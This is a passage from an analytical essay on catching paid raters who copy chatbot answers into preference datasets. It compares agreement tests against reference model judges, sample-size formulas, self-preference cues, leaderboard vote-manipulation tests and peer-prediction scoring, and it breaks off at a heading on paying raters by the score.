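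No one appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 papers and discusses only J-Detector on detecting model judgments. The closest recent evidence concerns scores in general. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference. Their ratings separated rejected papers from accepted ones, but not posters from the more prestigious talks, while human reviewers' median rating rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for talks. This suggests that models still spread their scores differently from people, although the comparison favors people because reviewers' ratings help decide which papers become talks.

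### Choices for someone designing a collection

The easiest change is to collect more labels from each rater. HelpSteer3 contains about 121,000 individual labels from more than 6,400 raters, or about 19 each after filtering. That is close to the 16 at which J-Detector reached an F1 of 85%, but well short of 50. If 1,200 raters had done the same work, each would have supplied about 100 labels.

Having fewer raters label more pairs each adds no rating time, and it leaves room to repeat pairs and check whether raters give the same answer twice. But the dataset then reflects fewer people's tastes, and each undetected model user spoils more of it. A buyer should still assign several raters to each pair, partly because later checks can then compare a rater with other people after allowing for what the model would choose.

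Using a graded scale probably adds little time, since the rater has already read both responses and only has to choose among six buttons instead of two, though none of these studies measured it. The extra noise also seems manageable. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. This was calculated after outliers were filtered out, so raw agreement would be lower. A buyer who doesn't trust the strengths can train on the direction alone and keep the strengths for checking, though the strengths can't reveal much about a rater who copies only the direction.

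Asking raters for several scores gives a detector the most information, but it is expensive. The HelpSteer2 project used at least three raters per response and had people review every annotation at least twice. Even after filtering, Wang and colleagues report agreement between raters (weighted kappa) of only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity, against 0.79 for helpfulness. Complexity scores also distinguished models from human raters most clearly on HelpSteer2, so the most useful score for detection may be among the least useful for training.

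In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys judged model-written legal work of three quality levels, sometimes by choosing between two documents and sometimes by scoring one against a detailed rubric. Choosing took less than half as long and recovered the intended order of quality far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubric.

The second result may not carry over to five general scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, points out that the researchers created the quality levels by prompting, which raised or lowered all aspects of quality together. A rubric is most useful when a document is strong in one respect and weak in another. *SoK* also points out that no one had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

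A reasonable compromise is to ask for a choice on every pair and several scores on a random tenth of them. If scoring a pair takes twice as long as choosing, this adds about 20% to the rating time, while scoring every pair would triple it. A rater with 200 pairs would score both responses in 20 of them on five qualities, which gives the checker 200 scores. A careful rater who uses a chatbot could do those 20 pairs by hand and use the chatbot for the rest, but those are also the most tedious pairs to do by hand.

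## Testing a rater's agreement with known model judges

J-Detector needs many example labels and performs poorly when a label records only which response the rater preferred. A simpler test, which works on such labels and needs no training, is to measure how often each rater agrees with a reference model judge and look for unusually high rates.

### Running the test

Suppose a rater has labeled 120 pairs. The checker chooses a reference judge and runs it on each pair four times, twice with each response shown first, because a model may answer differently on a second run or when the responses swap places. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where models compared AI-written research ideas, swapping the order changed up to a fifth of Claude Opus 4.8's choices on criteria such as novelty.

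Say the judge's four answers conflict on 20 pairs. The checker sets those pairs aside, since a rater who pasted one of them into the same model could have received either answer. On the remaining 100 pairs, the rater and the judge have an agreement rate of 81%.

Whether 81% is suspicious depends on how often honest raters agree with this judge on these pairs. To measure this, the checker needs raters who labeled the same pairs without a model, ideally under supervision. If they agree with the judge on 65% of pairs, an honest rater would reach 77% on 100 pairs by chance less than 1% of the time, so 81% is suspicious. If they average 78%, then 81% is not unusual.

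The comparison group has to label the same pairs as the rater, because easy pairs raise everyone's agreement rate. An honest rater who got easy pairs would look like a model user next to people who got hard ones. The group also has to be reasonably large. With twenty people labeling 50 pairs each, the average agreement rate could be off by about 3 points in either direction. An error of that size hardly matters if model users' agreement rate is 20 points above the average, but it matters a lot if the difference is only 5 points.

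### Choosing the model, the prompt and the pairs

The most useful reference judge is the chatbot that raters are most likely to use, even if another model has better judgment. Chatbots change every few months, so the checker should run the judge soon after the raters do the work, while the same version is still available.

The prompt should also resemble what a rater would type, probably something short like "which is better?". Developers of model judges usually refine the prompt until the judge's choices match people's. This refinement makes the judge less useful to a checker, who can't use a judge that chooses exactly as people do to tell model users from other raters.

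For the same reason, the most valuable pairs are those on which the judge's choice differs from most people's. If 90% of honest raters and 95% of model users would make the judge's choice, a model user's label adds 0.017 to the evidence on average, in the units of the earlier section on likelihood ratios. If only 30% of honest raters but 85% of model users would make that choice, the average is 0.65, almost 40 times as much. Eleven pairs of the second kind are enough to catch at least 90% of model users while flagging fewer than 1% of honest raters.

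Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *LLMAdBench*. They showed people and eight models the same chatbot answer with the same advertisement in two different places. When the ad was labeled "sponsored", people preferred it at the very end rather than late in the answer about 59% of the time, based on scores fitted to their choices and excluding ties. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the end at least 85% of the time. With a gap that wide, a checker would need only about 40 such pairs. Seven of the eight models preferred the end to every other position with or without the label, though not all as strongly, so these pairs could help even a checker who doesn't know which chatbot a rater consulted.

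This test may work better on pairs that are a matter of taste than on pairs with a checkable answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with human ones for answers in Indian languages. For scores of whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between two models and 0.36 between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. For task quality, which had verifiable requirements, the correlation between a model and a person rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. The models included GPT-4 and Grok 4, so newer ones may differ.

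When three supervised raters all disagree with the judge on a pair, the cause could be a real difference in taste or coincidence. If the checker selects many such pairs and then uses the same three raters as the comparison group, honest raters will seem to agree with the judge less often than they do. The checker should select pairs using one group of honest raters and measure the rate of agreement with the judge using another.

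### Measured agreement between people and models

Several recent studies suggest what agreement rates to expect. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students and six models from 2024 or earlier judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. *Distill, Debate, Discover* compared people with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 pairs of research ideas. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had two researchers label 400 pairs of chatbot answers, then compared a panel of older open models with the labels on which both agreed. *MindTailor* (2026), on replies to people seeking emotional support, and *ScholarPeer* (2026), on AI-written peer reviews, report only how often models agree with one another.

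| Study | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 77–80% | 74–90% | 90–96% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44% | 64–65% | 82% |
| Awuni and colleagues | 67% | 57% (panel and human consensus) | – |
| Ai and colleagues | – | 44–50% | – |
| *MindTailor*, counting ties | – | – | 66–76% |
| *MindTailor*, leaving out ties | – | – | 82–91% |
| *ScholarPeer* | – | – | 77–88% |

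Agreement rates vary so much between tasks that a checker can't take a baseline from a published study. But in both studies that measured all three kinds of agreement, two models agreed most often, a person and a model came next, and two people agreed least. On 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.45 between models and 0.13 between a model and a person.

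Agreement between models helps the test, because raters who use a model will tend to resemble the reference judge even if they consulted a different chatbot. But the models did not agree closely on the advertising pairs, where the two responses differ very little. The average kappa between models on those pairs was only about 0.4.

Ties account for much of the gap in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. GPT-5.6 Sol and a person chose opposite sides in 10% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 and a person did so in 7%, and the two models did so in 7%. In most of the other disagreements, one called a tie and the other didn't. Many rating forms don't allow ties, and on those the gap between honest raters and model users could be much smaller than 64% against 82%.

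The figures from Jin and colleagues are probably a better guide to such forms. A person and a model agreed on 83% of pairs on average, and two models agreed on 93%. Two of the three students agreed with every model more often than with either fellow student. The third agreed with the models about as often as with the other students, so honest raters can differ a lot in how closely they match a model.

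Most older figures are for GPT-4. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked experts to relabel pairs that visitors had voted on at the voting site of the same name, also known as LMArena. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 76% of pairs and with individual experts on 76% to 81%. The experts agreed with one another on 79% of pairs in one set and 90% in another. In 2024, a checker would have struggled to tell GPT-4 from a competent person by agreement rate alone.

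### How many labels the test needs

A buyer might want to flag only 1% of honest raters and catch 90% of model users. Let h be the agreement rate of honest raters and u that of model users. If every honest rater has the same underlying rate, the number of labels needed from each rater is roughly

n = [ (2.33 × √(h(1 − h)) + 1.28 × √(u(1 − u))) / (u − h) ]²

The square roots measure how much luck affects a single label. The 2.33 corresponds to a false flag rate of 1%, and the 1.28 to a detection rate of 90%. With h at 65% and u at 85%, the top of the fraction is 1.57 and the bottom is 0.20, and squaring the ratio gives about 62 labels. The checker then flags anyone whose agreement rate is above about 79%.

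| Situation | Honest raters | Model users | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, model used on every pair | 65% | 85% | about 62 |
| Average rates from Jin and colleagues | 83% | 93% | about 144 |
| Wide gap, model used on three pairs in ten | 65% | 71% | about 800 |
| Narrow gap, model used on every pair | 70% | 75% | about 1,050 |

A false flag rate of 1% is a looser standard than the earlier likelihood ratio of 1,000. If 50 of 1,000 raters use a model, the test catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so more than one in six flagged raters is honest.

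Partial use is expensive to detect because most of the labels are still the rater's own. A rater who agrees with the judge 65% of the time when working alone, and 85% when using a model, reaches only 71% by using the model on three pairs in ten:

0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 85% = 71%

That calculation assumes the rater uses the chatbot on random pairs. Someone who uses it on the hard ones should be easier to catch. Suppose this rater alone would match the judge on only half of the hard pairs, while the chatbot would still match the judge on 85%. The overall agreement rate then rises to about 75.5%, and the checker needs about 250 labels instead of 800. In practice, models probably also disagree with one another more on hard pairs, which would increase the number of labels needed.

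All these numbers are best cases. They treat honest raters as identical, and they ignore any error in the comparison group's average.

### When the checker has the wrong model or prompt

The checker usually has to guess which chatbot a rater used. *ScholarPeer* gives a rough idea of how much a wrong guess can lower the measured agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash agreed with each other on 88% of pairs, while each agreed with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 77% to 79%.

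Suppose honest raters would agree with any of these judges on 70% of pairs. If the checker picks a judge from the same family as the model a rater used, that rater would agree with the judge on 88% of pairs, and the checker needs about 68 labels to detect the difference. With a judge from another family, the rater's agreement would be only 78%, and the checker needs about 400 labels.

If the rater's prompt is worded differently from the checker's and this changes one in ten of the chatbot's choices, the gap shrinks as much as if the rater had deliberately reversed one label in ten. In the 65% and 85% example, the number of labels needed rises from 62 to about 160. The rater might also have told the chatbot about their own tastes or continued an old conversation, and the checker can't reproduce either.

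The obvious remedy is to run several judges and prompts and flag a rater who agrees unusually often with any of them. False flags add up across judges, as they do across detectors, so each judge needs a stricter threshold. With ten judges, a false flag rate of 0.1% for each keeps the total at or below 1%. If one of the ten matches the judge the rater used, the example with 65% and 85% agreement then takes about 93 labels instead of 62, which is a small drawback compared with testing against the wrong judge.

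Another option is to combine the judges by majority vote and compare raters with the result. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more models brings the scores closer to the models' shared preferences rather than to human opinion. This is a serious flaw for someone who wants to replace human raters, but it is useful for detecting chatbot use, since a rater's unknown chatbot probably shares those preferences.

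### Can self-preference identify the model?

Models tend to favor their own writing, so a rater who keeps choosing responses by GPT models might be copying from ChatGPT. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. All eight showed the effect, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

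Moving up 1.22 positions means beating 1.22 more of the seven competitors, which raises the win rate by about 17 percentage points. If the effect were as strong in ordinary pairs, about 100 pairs might be enough to detect it, but every pair would have to include a response by the exact model the rater used. In medical conversations, the effect was only about half as large.

Judges' bias toward other models from their own family is weaker. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four families of open models, including Llama and Qwen, on pairs of responses from different families. Judges favored their own family's responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other judges favored those responses. Detecting this bias would take about 460 labels where it is strongest and about 2,800 where it is weakest.

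This habit is also easy to measure wrongly. Measuring how much more a judge supported its own family than other families made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen's responses were mostly better and Yi's were mostly worse. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's responses, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. A checker should likewise compare how often a rater and other raters chose the GPT responses in the same pairs, because a rater who mostly picks GPT responses may just be picking the better ones.

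Even a real preference for one family's responses might not identify the model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored text they could predict easily, and that controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Another company's model that writes in a similar way could show the same preference. Some models hardly favor themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found clear self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in earlier Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B.

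A more basic problem is that a company improving its own chatbot may show raters two responses from that chatbot. Both responses then come from the same model family, so self-preference gives no clue. Any pair can still be used to test which of several judges agrees most with the rater. With the *ScholarPeer* figures, telling 88% agreement from 78% takes about 190 labels. Self-preference is therefore at most a supporting clue about which model a rater used, once other evidence suggests that they used one.

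### Testing whether a rater votes like ordinary people

A checker without a reference judge can test whether a rater's choices look like other people's. Chatbot Arena has used such a test to find suspicious voters.

The original test compares each vote with past votes on the same two models. It calculates a p-value for the vote, which is small when few earlier voters favored the second model as strongly as the new voter does. It adds up −2 times the logarithm of each p-value and flags the voter if the total is too high at any of five random points in their first 100 votes. Chiang and colleagues tried it on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 unusual users and one normal user. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same method.

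Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, proposed a simpler test. They were worried about people who vote repeatedly for one model to raise its ranking. Let P(x) be the share of ordinary voters who would cast vote x. The test gives a voter the score

T = −2 × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂) + … + ln P(xₙ)]

Rare votes raise the score more than common votes do. The site then simulates many ordinary voters facing the same choices and counts how many score at least as high. If fewer than 1% do, it flags the real voter.

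For example, a voter might cast ten votes on pairs where 80% of people prefer one of the two models. Each vote with the majority adds 0.45 to the score, and each vote against it adds 3.22. An ordinary voter sides with the majority about eight times and scores about 10. The test flags only voters who side with the minority at least six times.

Someone who sides with the majority all ten times scores 4.5, the lowest possible score, so no simulated voter can look less suspicious. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness in their simulations. The test caught attackers who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but attackers who followed the public ranking on those models easily avoided detection.

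A good model judge will often pick the response that most people prefer. When 80% of people prefer the same response, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but someone who always picks the popular response agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The rates in the study by Jin and colleagues fit this pattern, with people agreeing with models on 83% of pairs and with one another on 78%. A rater who copies such a model would therefore pass a test for unusual votes more easily than most honest raters.

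A checker could reverse the test and flag raters who side with the majority too often. An honest rater would side with the majority on 21 of these pairs in a row less than 1% of the time. But careful raters also tend to choose the popular response, especially when it is better.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly wrong ranking instead. Random changes to the published scores put some models in the wrong order, and an attacker who trusts the ranking copies the mistakes. The site then calculates how much more probable the votes are under the false ranking than under the true one. Larger changes make attackers easier to catch but the ranking less useful to everyone else.

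Label buyers can't alter the chatbots that raters use, but they can include pairs on which those chatbots are known to make unpopular choices. The advertising pairs could serve this purpose. A rater who follows the model on such pairs will disagree with the majority, so comparing raters with the majority vote becomes informative again.

The ordinary-voter test is more useful against random clicking, which the agreement test misses, but it needs many votes or fairly clear pairs. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had four motivated students compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. The students often agreed with one another at close to chance level, so disagreement on a few such questions is weak evidence of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the chatbots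 instead, because people who disagree on single answers often agree on which chatbot is better. Random clicking produces a jumbled ranking, but a rater who copies a good model judge will probably produce a normal one.

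## Scoring raters on what they share with other people beyond the model

A rater who copies a good model judge sides with the majority on most pairs, so comparing raters with the majority won't expose the copying. But honest raters agree with one another on some pairs where the model chose differently, and a copier gives the model's answer on those pairs. Zhang and colleagues built a test on this difference. They started from peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring people when nobody knows the right answer, based on how their answers relate to other people's.

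### Peer prediction and shared shortcuts

The simplest version gives a rater a point for each match with another rater who labeled the same item. It works badly when one answer is very common. If 95% of the comments in a batch are harmless, someone who labels everything "harmless" without reading will match a careful rater about 95% of the time.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced the correlated agreement mechanism, which takes how often a rater and another person agree on the same item and subtracts how often the rater's answer on one item matches the other person's answer on a different item. Someone who always says "harmless" matches just as often across different items, so their score is zero. Two careful raters who each choose A half the time and agree on 75% of pairs score 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

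This version also rewards raters who use the same chatbot, because the penalty cancels agreement that comes from always giving the same answer but not agreement that comes from a shared source. Two raters who paste every pair into the same chatbot may agree on all of them. If they do, and the chatbot picks A half the time, their answers to different pairs match only 50% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, twice the careful raters' score.

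Economists and computer scientists knew about this weakness before modern chatbots. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) considered students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's argument takes effort, but grammatical mistakes are easy to spot, and two students who grade on grammar will agree closely. Gao and colleagues proved that a scheme using only the raters' reports, with no prior knowledge of how honest answers are distributed, can't guarantee that honest work is rewarded at least as well as a shared shortcut.

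A shortcut can even lead people who know better to give the wrong answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert who earns points for agreement does better by saying Florida than by giving the correct answer, Maine.

People do exploit such schemes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid online workers played a simple peer prediction game. Over many rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and the scheme produced less truthful reports than simply asking. Raters who use the same chatbot coordinate without meaning to, starting with the first pair they label.

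Collusion is still a problem in newer work. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, but its main theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone.

### Comparing pairs on which the judge made the same choice

A label buyer can run a chatbot on the pairs and use its choices as a reference, whereas a teacher can't easily list every shortcut students might take. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much one rater's label helps predict another's when the chatbot's label is already known. Kong and Schoenebeck had already proposed this way of separating information that takes effort to get from information that takes little, but they assumed that people who work harder also know what lazier people would answer. A checker who has the chatbot's labels doesn't need that assumption.

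The checker first sorts the pairs by the judge's choice. In the group where the judge chose A, the calculation for one rater goes as follows:

1. Take a pair that the rater labeled and pick another rater, the peer, who labeled it too. Add 1 if they agree.
2. Pick a different pair from the same group that the peer also labeled. Subtract 1 if the peer's answer there matches the rater's answer on the original pair.
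3. Repeat for the rater's other pairs in the group and take the average.

The checker does the same for the group where the judge chose B, then averages the two results, weighting each by how often the judge made that choice. Zhang and colleagues call this the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism.

Suppose that on pairs where the judge chose A, two honest raters each choose A 70% of the time, and both choose A on 55% of the pairs. Each rater alone chooses A on another 15%, and both choose B on the remaining 15%. They therefore agree on 55% + 15% = 70% of the pairs. If we compare one rater's answer on one pair with the other's answer on a different pair, they match only by chance, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The score is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12.

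Someone who copies the judge always says A in this group. An honest peer says A 70% of the time, so the two agree on 70% of the pairs. Two honest raters agree just as often, so you can't distinguish the copier from an honest rater by raw agreement. But the copier also matches the peer's answers on different pairs 70% of the time, so the copier's score is zero.

| Rater compared with an honest peer | Chooses A | Agreement on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
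|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.12 |
| Copies the judge | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The honest rater's score comes entirely from knowing when to reject the judge's choice. The two honest raters both choose B on the same 15% of the pairs, while two people who each chose B on a random 30% would both choose it on only 9%.

Random clickers also score zero, which is useful because the plain agreement test from the previous section misses them. The checker can find out which kind of low scorer a rater is by looking at how often the rater agrees with the judge. Some low scorers will be honest people with unusual tastes.

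On a graded scale, the checker also has to decide which answers count as agreement. The mechanism learns this from the data by treating two answers, such as "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better", as a match if they appear on the same pair more often than expected by chance.

The score is noisy, so with the numbers above and one peer per pair, a checker would need about 180 labels from each rater to catch 90% of copiers while flagging 1% of honest raters. Having several peers on each pair would reduce that number. The plain agreement test would need only about 13 labels per rater, because honest raters match the judge on 70% of these pairs and the copier matches it on all of them. However, the plain test requires a comparison group of people known to have worked without a model, while a checker can rank raters by the conditioned score without such a group if most of the pool is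 honest.

### The assumptions, and the ones that failed

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, one much stronger than the other. The stronger one is that no way of using a chatbot, however elaborate, can raise a rater's expected score noticeably above that of honest work. It requires that, once the checker knows the judge's label, a model user's label gives almost no further information about the right answer, and two model users' labels give almost no further information about each other.

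The weaker guarantee covers only raters who follow the naive strategy from the first section, judging some pairs themselves and copying or guessing on the rest. For these raters, honest work earns the highest score if the labels of two honest raters are more closely related than the labels of two raters when one or both use the model. As before, this relationship is measured among pairs on which the judge made the same choice.

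To test the assumptions, Zhang and colleagues had five models label each item three times. One answer served as the reference judge's label, and the other two as the labels of two model users. Two randomly chosen human labels served as the labels of honest raters.

Neither requirement of the strong guarantee held in the data. Even when all three answers came from the same model, two of them were still correlated once the third was known. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, and more on some pairs than on others. Suppose that among the pairs where the judge chose A, the chatbot would choose A every time on half and only 60% of the time on the other half. Two raters who copied it would then give matching answers 76% of the time on the same pair and 68% of the time on different pairs, for a score of 0.08. Dropping the pairs on which the judge's repeated answers conflict, as in the plain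 agreement test, should remove much of this remaining correlation.

The weaker assumption worked better. When the judge was the model the raters copied, two people were always more closely related than a model user and a person. When the judge was a different model, the connection between a model user and a person was often much stronger, so the wrong judge can make the method fail.

Two model users' answers were also less closely related than two people's in every case except GPT-4 on preference labels. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a form of mutual information that equals twice the score, so the honest raters in the example above would have 0.24. Two GPT-4 users had 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people. With the other four models, the value for two users on the same data was lower than for two people, but by only 0.04 to 0.05.

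GPT-4 users could therefore outscore honest raters, but only if they made up enough of the pool, because otherwise each of them would mostly be compared with honest raters. If GPT-4 users shared nothing with honest raters beyond the judge's label, they would outscore them once they made up about 47% of the pool. Any remaining connection with honest raters lowers that figure slightly.

The proofs also assume that all pairs are interchangeable and all honest raters are alike. Neither assumption holds in preference work, where one pair might concern a recipe and the next a legal question, and people's tastes differ.

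### The preference experiment

For preference labels, Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. The raters used a five-step scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", with a tie in the middle. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) count 227 raters, who gave about 180 labels each on average. After they removed pairs with very long texts, 26% of the remaining labels were ties.

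*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that on about 39% of the pairs, these raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. The weighted kappa was only 0.27. In a sample of these disagreements examined by hand, preferences about length played a part in 38% and mistakes in the responses in only 14%. Honest raters therefore have less in common here than on a task with clear answers, and the conditioned score depends on what they share.

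MultiPref has no record of who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They picked raters at random and replaced all their labels. Up to 20% of the pool became model users, with a model's label on every pair. Up to another 20% got labels drawn at random in the same proportions as the whole dataset, and up to another 20% got the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers treated the remaining raters as honest.

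They compared the conditioned score with four alternatives:

- the rate of agreement with other raters
- the original correlated agreement score, which ignores the judge
- the rate of agreement with other raters against the judge
- a classical error model from 1979, known as Dawid-Skene

The error model estimates the right answer to each question and each rater's tendency to make particular mistakes, then uses each estimate to improve the other until neither changes much.

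With GPT-4 users in the pool, the conditioned score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the alternatives. It also varied much less across trials. Its 10th-percentile AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the alternatives, which means they sometimes ranked honest raters as more suspicious than cheaters.

The results were different when the simulated raters copied weaker models.

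| Model copied | Agreement with other raters | Classical error model | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The error model won or tied in all four of these cases. The weaker models' labels resembled people's less closely, so raters who copied them stood out as unreliable and the checker hardly needed a judge. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a person's than two experts' labels were to each other, at least before conditioning, so the error model would score a GPT-4 user as an unusually good rater. Today's chatbots are probably closer to GPT-4 in this respect than to a small model from 2024, which makes the first row the relevant one for a checker now.

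The method did about as well or better on a second dataset, in which crowd workers marked social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In detecting raters who used GPT-4, its AUC was 0.85 for hateful comments, 0.94 for offensive and 0.91 for toxic. The original correlated agreement score had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92, so conditioning on the judge helped much less here than it did for preferences.

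The checker can run the judge on only some of the items. In a test with model users at 15% of the pool, having the judge label half the items was enough to beat the original score in all but one combination of dataset and model. In the easiest cases, a fifth was enough.

### What an AUC of 0.85 is worth

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 0.85 means a threshold with a 5% false flag rate catches about 43% of model users. In a pool of 1,000 raters with 50 model users, it would catch about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 48 honest raters. This is better than J-Detector's result on HelpSteer3, but it required about 180 labels per rater, while J-Detector used four.

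The AUC for model users alone is probably lower than 0.85, which is the figure for all three kinds of cheater together. On average, only about a third of the cheaters used a model. When the simulated raters copied weaker models, the pooled AUC was about 0.93. If the other cheaters were just as easy to catch in the GPT-4 test, the AUC for GPT-4 users alone would have to be near 0.70 for the average to be 0.85. This rough estimate may be too low, because conditioning on GPT-4 also lowers honest raters' scores and so makes every kind of cheater harder to catch.

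The human labels could cause an error in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues treated everyone they hadn't replaced as honest, though they acknowledge that some of the original raters may have been cheating. This is a real possibility in paid online work, since nine researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had heard about model use from the workers themselves. If a tenth of MultiPref's supposedly honest raters had been indistinguishable from the simulated cheaters, a true AUC of 0.89 would have come out as 0.85.

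The simulated model users were also the easiest kind to catch, because they copied every label. In the worked example, a rater who copies the judge on a random half of pairs scores 0.06. A rater who copies on a fifth of pairs scores about 0.096, and distinguishing that from 0.12 would take more than 4,000 labels.

### Newer models

The method works only if people still have something in common that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues expect the gap between models and people to shrink. They also warn that if models became much better than people at a task, what people share beyond the model could be mistakes, and raters would score higher for making them.

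The agreement rates in the previous section allow a rough check. If two people each agree with a judge on a share m of pairs, and their disagreements with the judge are independent, they will agree with each other on m² + (1 − m)² of the pairs. In the study by Jin and colleagues, a person and a model agreed on 83% of pairs, so two people with nothing else in common would agree on about 72%, but they agreed on 78%. The difference of 0.06 estimates an honest rater's score and is half the score in the worked example.

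*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides more recent evidence, though on a different task. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5, the newest, applied the same written rules to political texts from 14 published studies. In the seven tasks on which people were more consistent, agreement between people averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people. In the other seven tasks, those models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

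The method may still work if two runs of the same chatbot are more alike than two people are. The judge's label would then account for nearly everything in a copier's label but leave unexplained a good part of what two people have in common. The same rough check on the seven more consistent tasks gives a difference of about 0.11. The true figure is probably smaller, because most texts in several of these tasks had the same label and because the average includes some weak models. Still, the difference suggests that people had something in common that the models missed.

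Raters who copy different chatbots are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that older methods catch such raters easily because their labels don't match one another. That was true of the weak models in their table, but two models in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed on 93% of pairs, so older methods may miss raters who copy different modern chatbots.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagree mostly about texts that divide people. In the more consistent tasks, two models gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which all three people agreed, and to about a quarter of the texts on which they didn't. So on hard items, raters who copy different chatbots may disagree in much the same way as honest raters do, and one judge's label won't explain all their choices.

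If a checker doesn't know which chatbot raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model as the judge and keeping the lowest. An honest rater should score well with every judge, while a copier should score badly with at least one. The method remained the steadiest when simulated cheaters chose between two models at random. Here too, each added judge can wrongly flag more honest raters, so the checker should set the threshold using honest raters' lowest scores.

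### Raters who combine their own view with the model's

The weaker guarantee doesn't cover people who form an opinion, look at the chatbot's choice, and then decide. Asking for a second opinion like this is ordinary, although Zhang and colleagues call such strategies complex and impractical, which may be true of a deliberate scheme to raise one's score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a large effect in an experiment with 410 raters on subjective tasks. People who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them, their labels as a group moved toward the model's, and they reported more confidence in the task.

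In the worked example, an honest rater chooses B on 30% of the pairs where the judge chose A. On half of those, the peer also chooses B. Suppose the rater now consults the chatbot and gives way on half of these disagreements. The resulting score depends on which ones:

| The rater gives way on | Score |
|---|---|
| A random half of the disagreements | 0.06 |
| Twice as many where the peer chose A as where the peer chose B | 0.11 |
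| Only those where the peer chose A | 0.21 |

A rater who defers to the chatbot at random gets the same score as one who skips half the pairs and copies the chatbot's answers. But people probably defer mostly when their own preference is weak, and others are less likely to share a weak preference. The second row, where the score is almost as high as an honest rater's, may therefore be more realistic. In the extreme case, where the advice replaces only the rater's eccentric choices, the score rises well above the honest rater's 0.12.

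Zhang and colleagues prove that something similar can happen when two raters do this. In the most extreme version of their example, each rater answers "no" only when both their own view and the model's are "no". The two raters then agree on every question, while two honest raters agree on 75%. Chance agreement is 50% in both cases. A high score is therefore evidence that a rater contributes something beyond the model's choice, but not that the rater worked without a model.

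### Paying raters by the score

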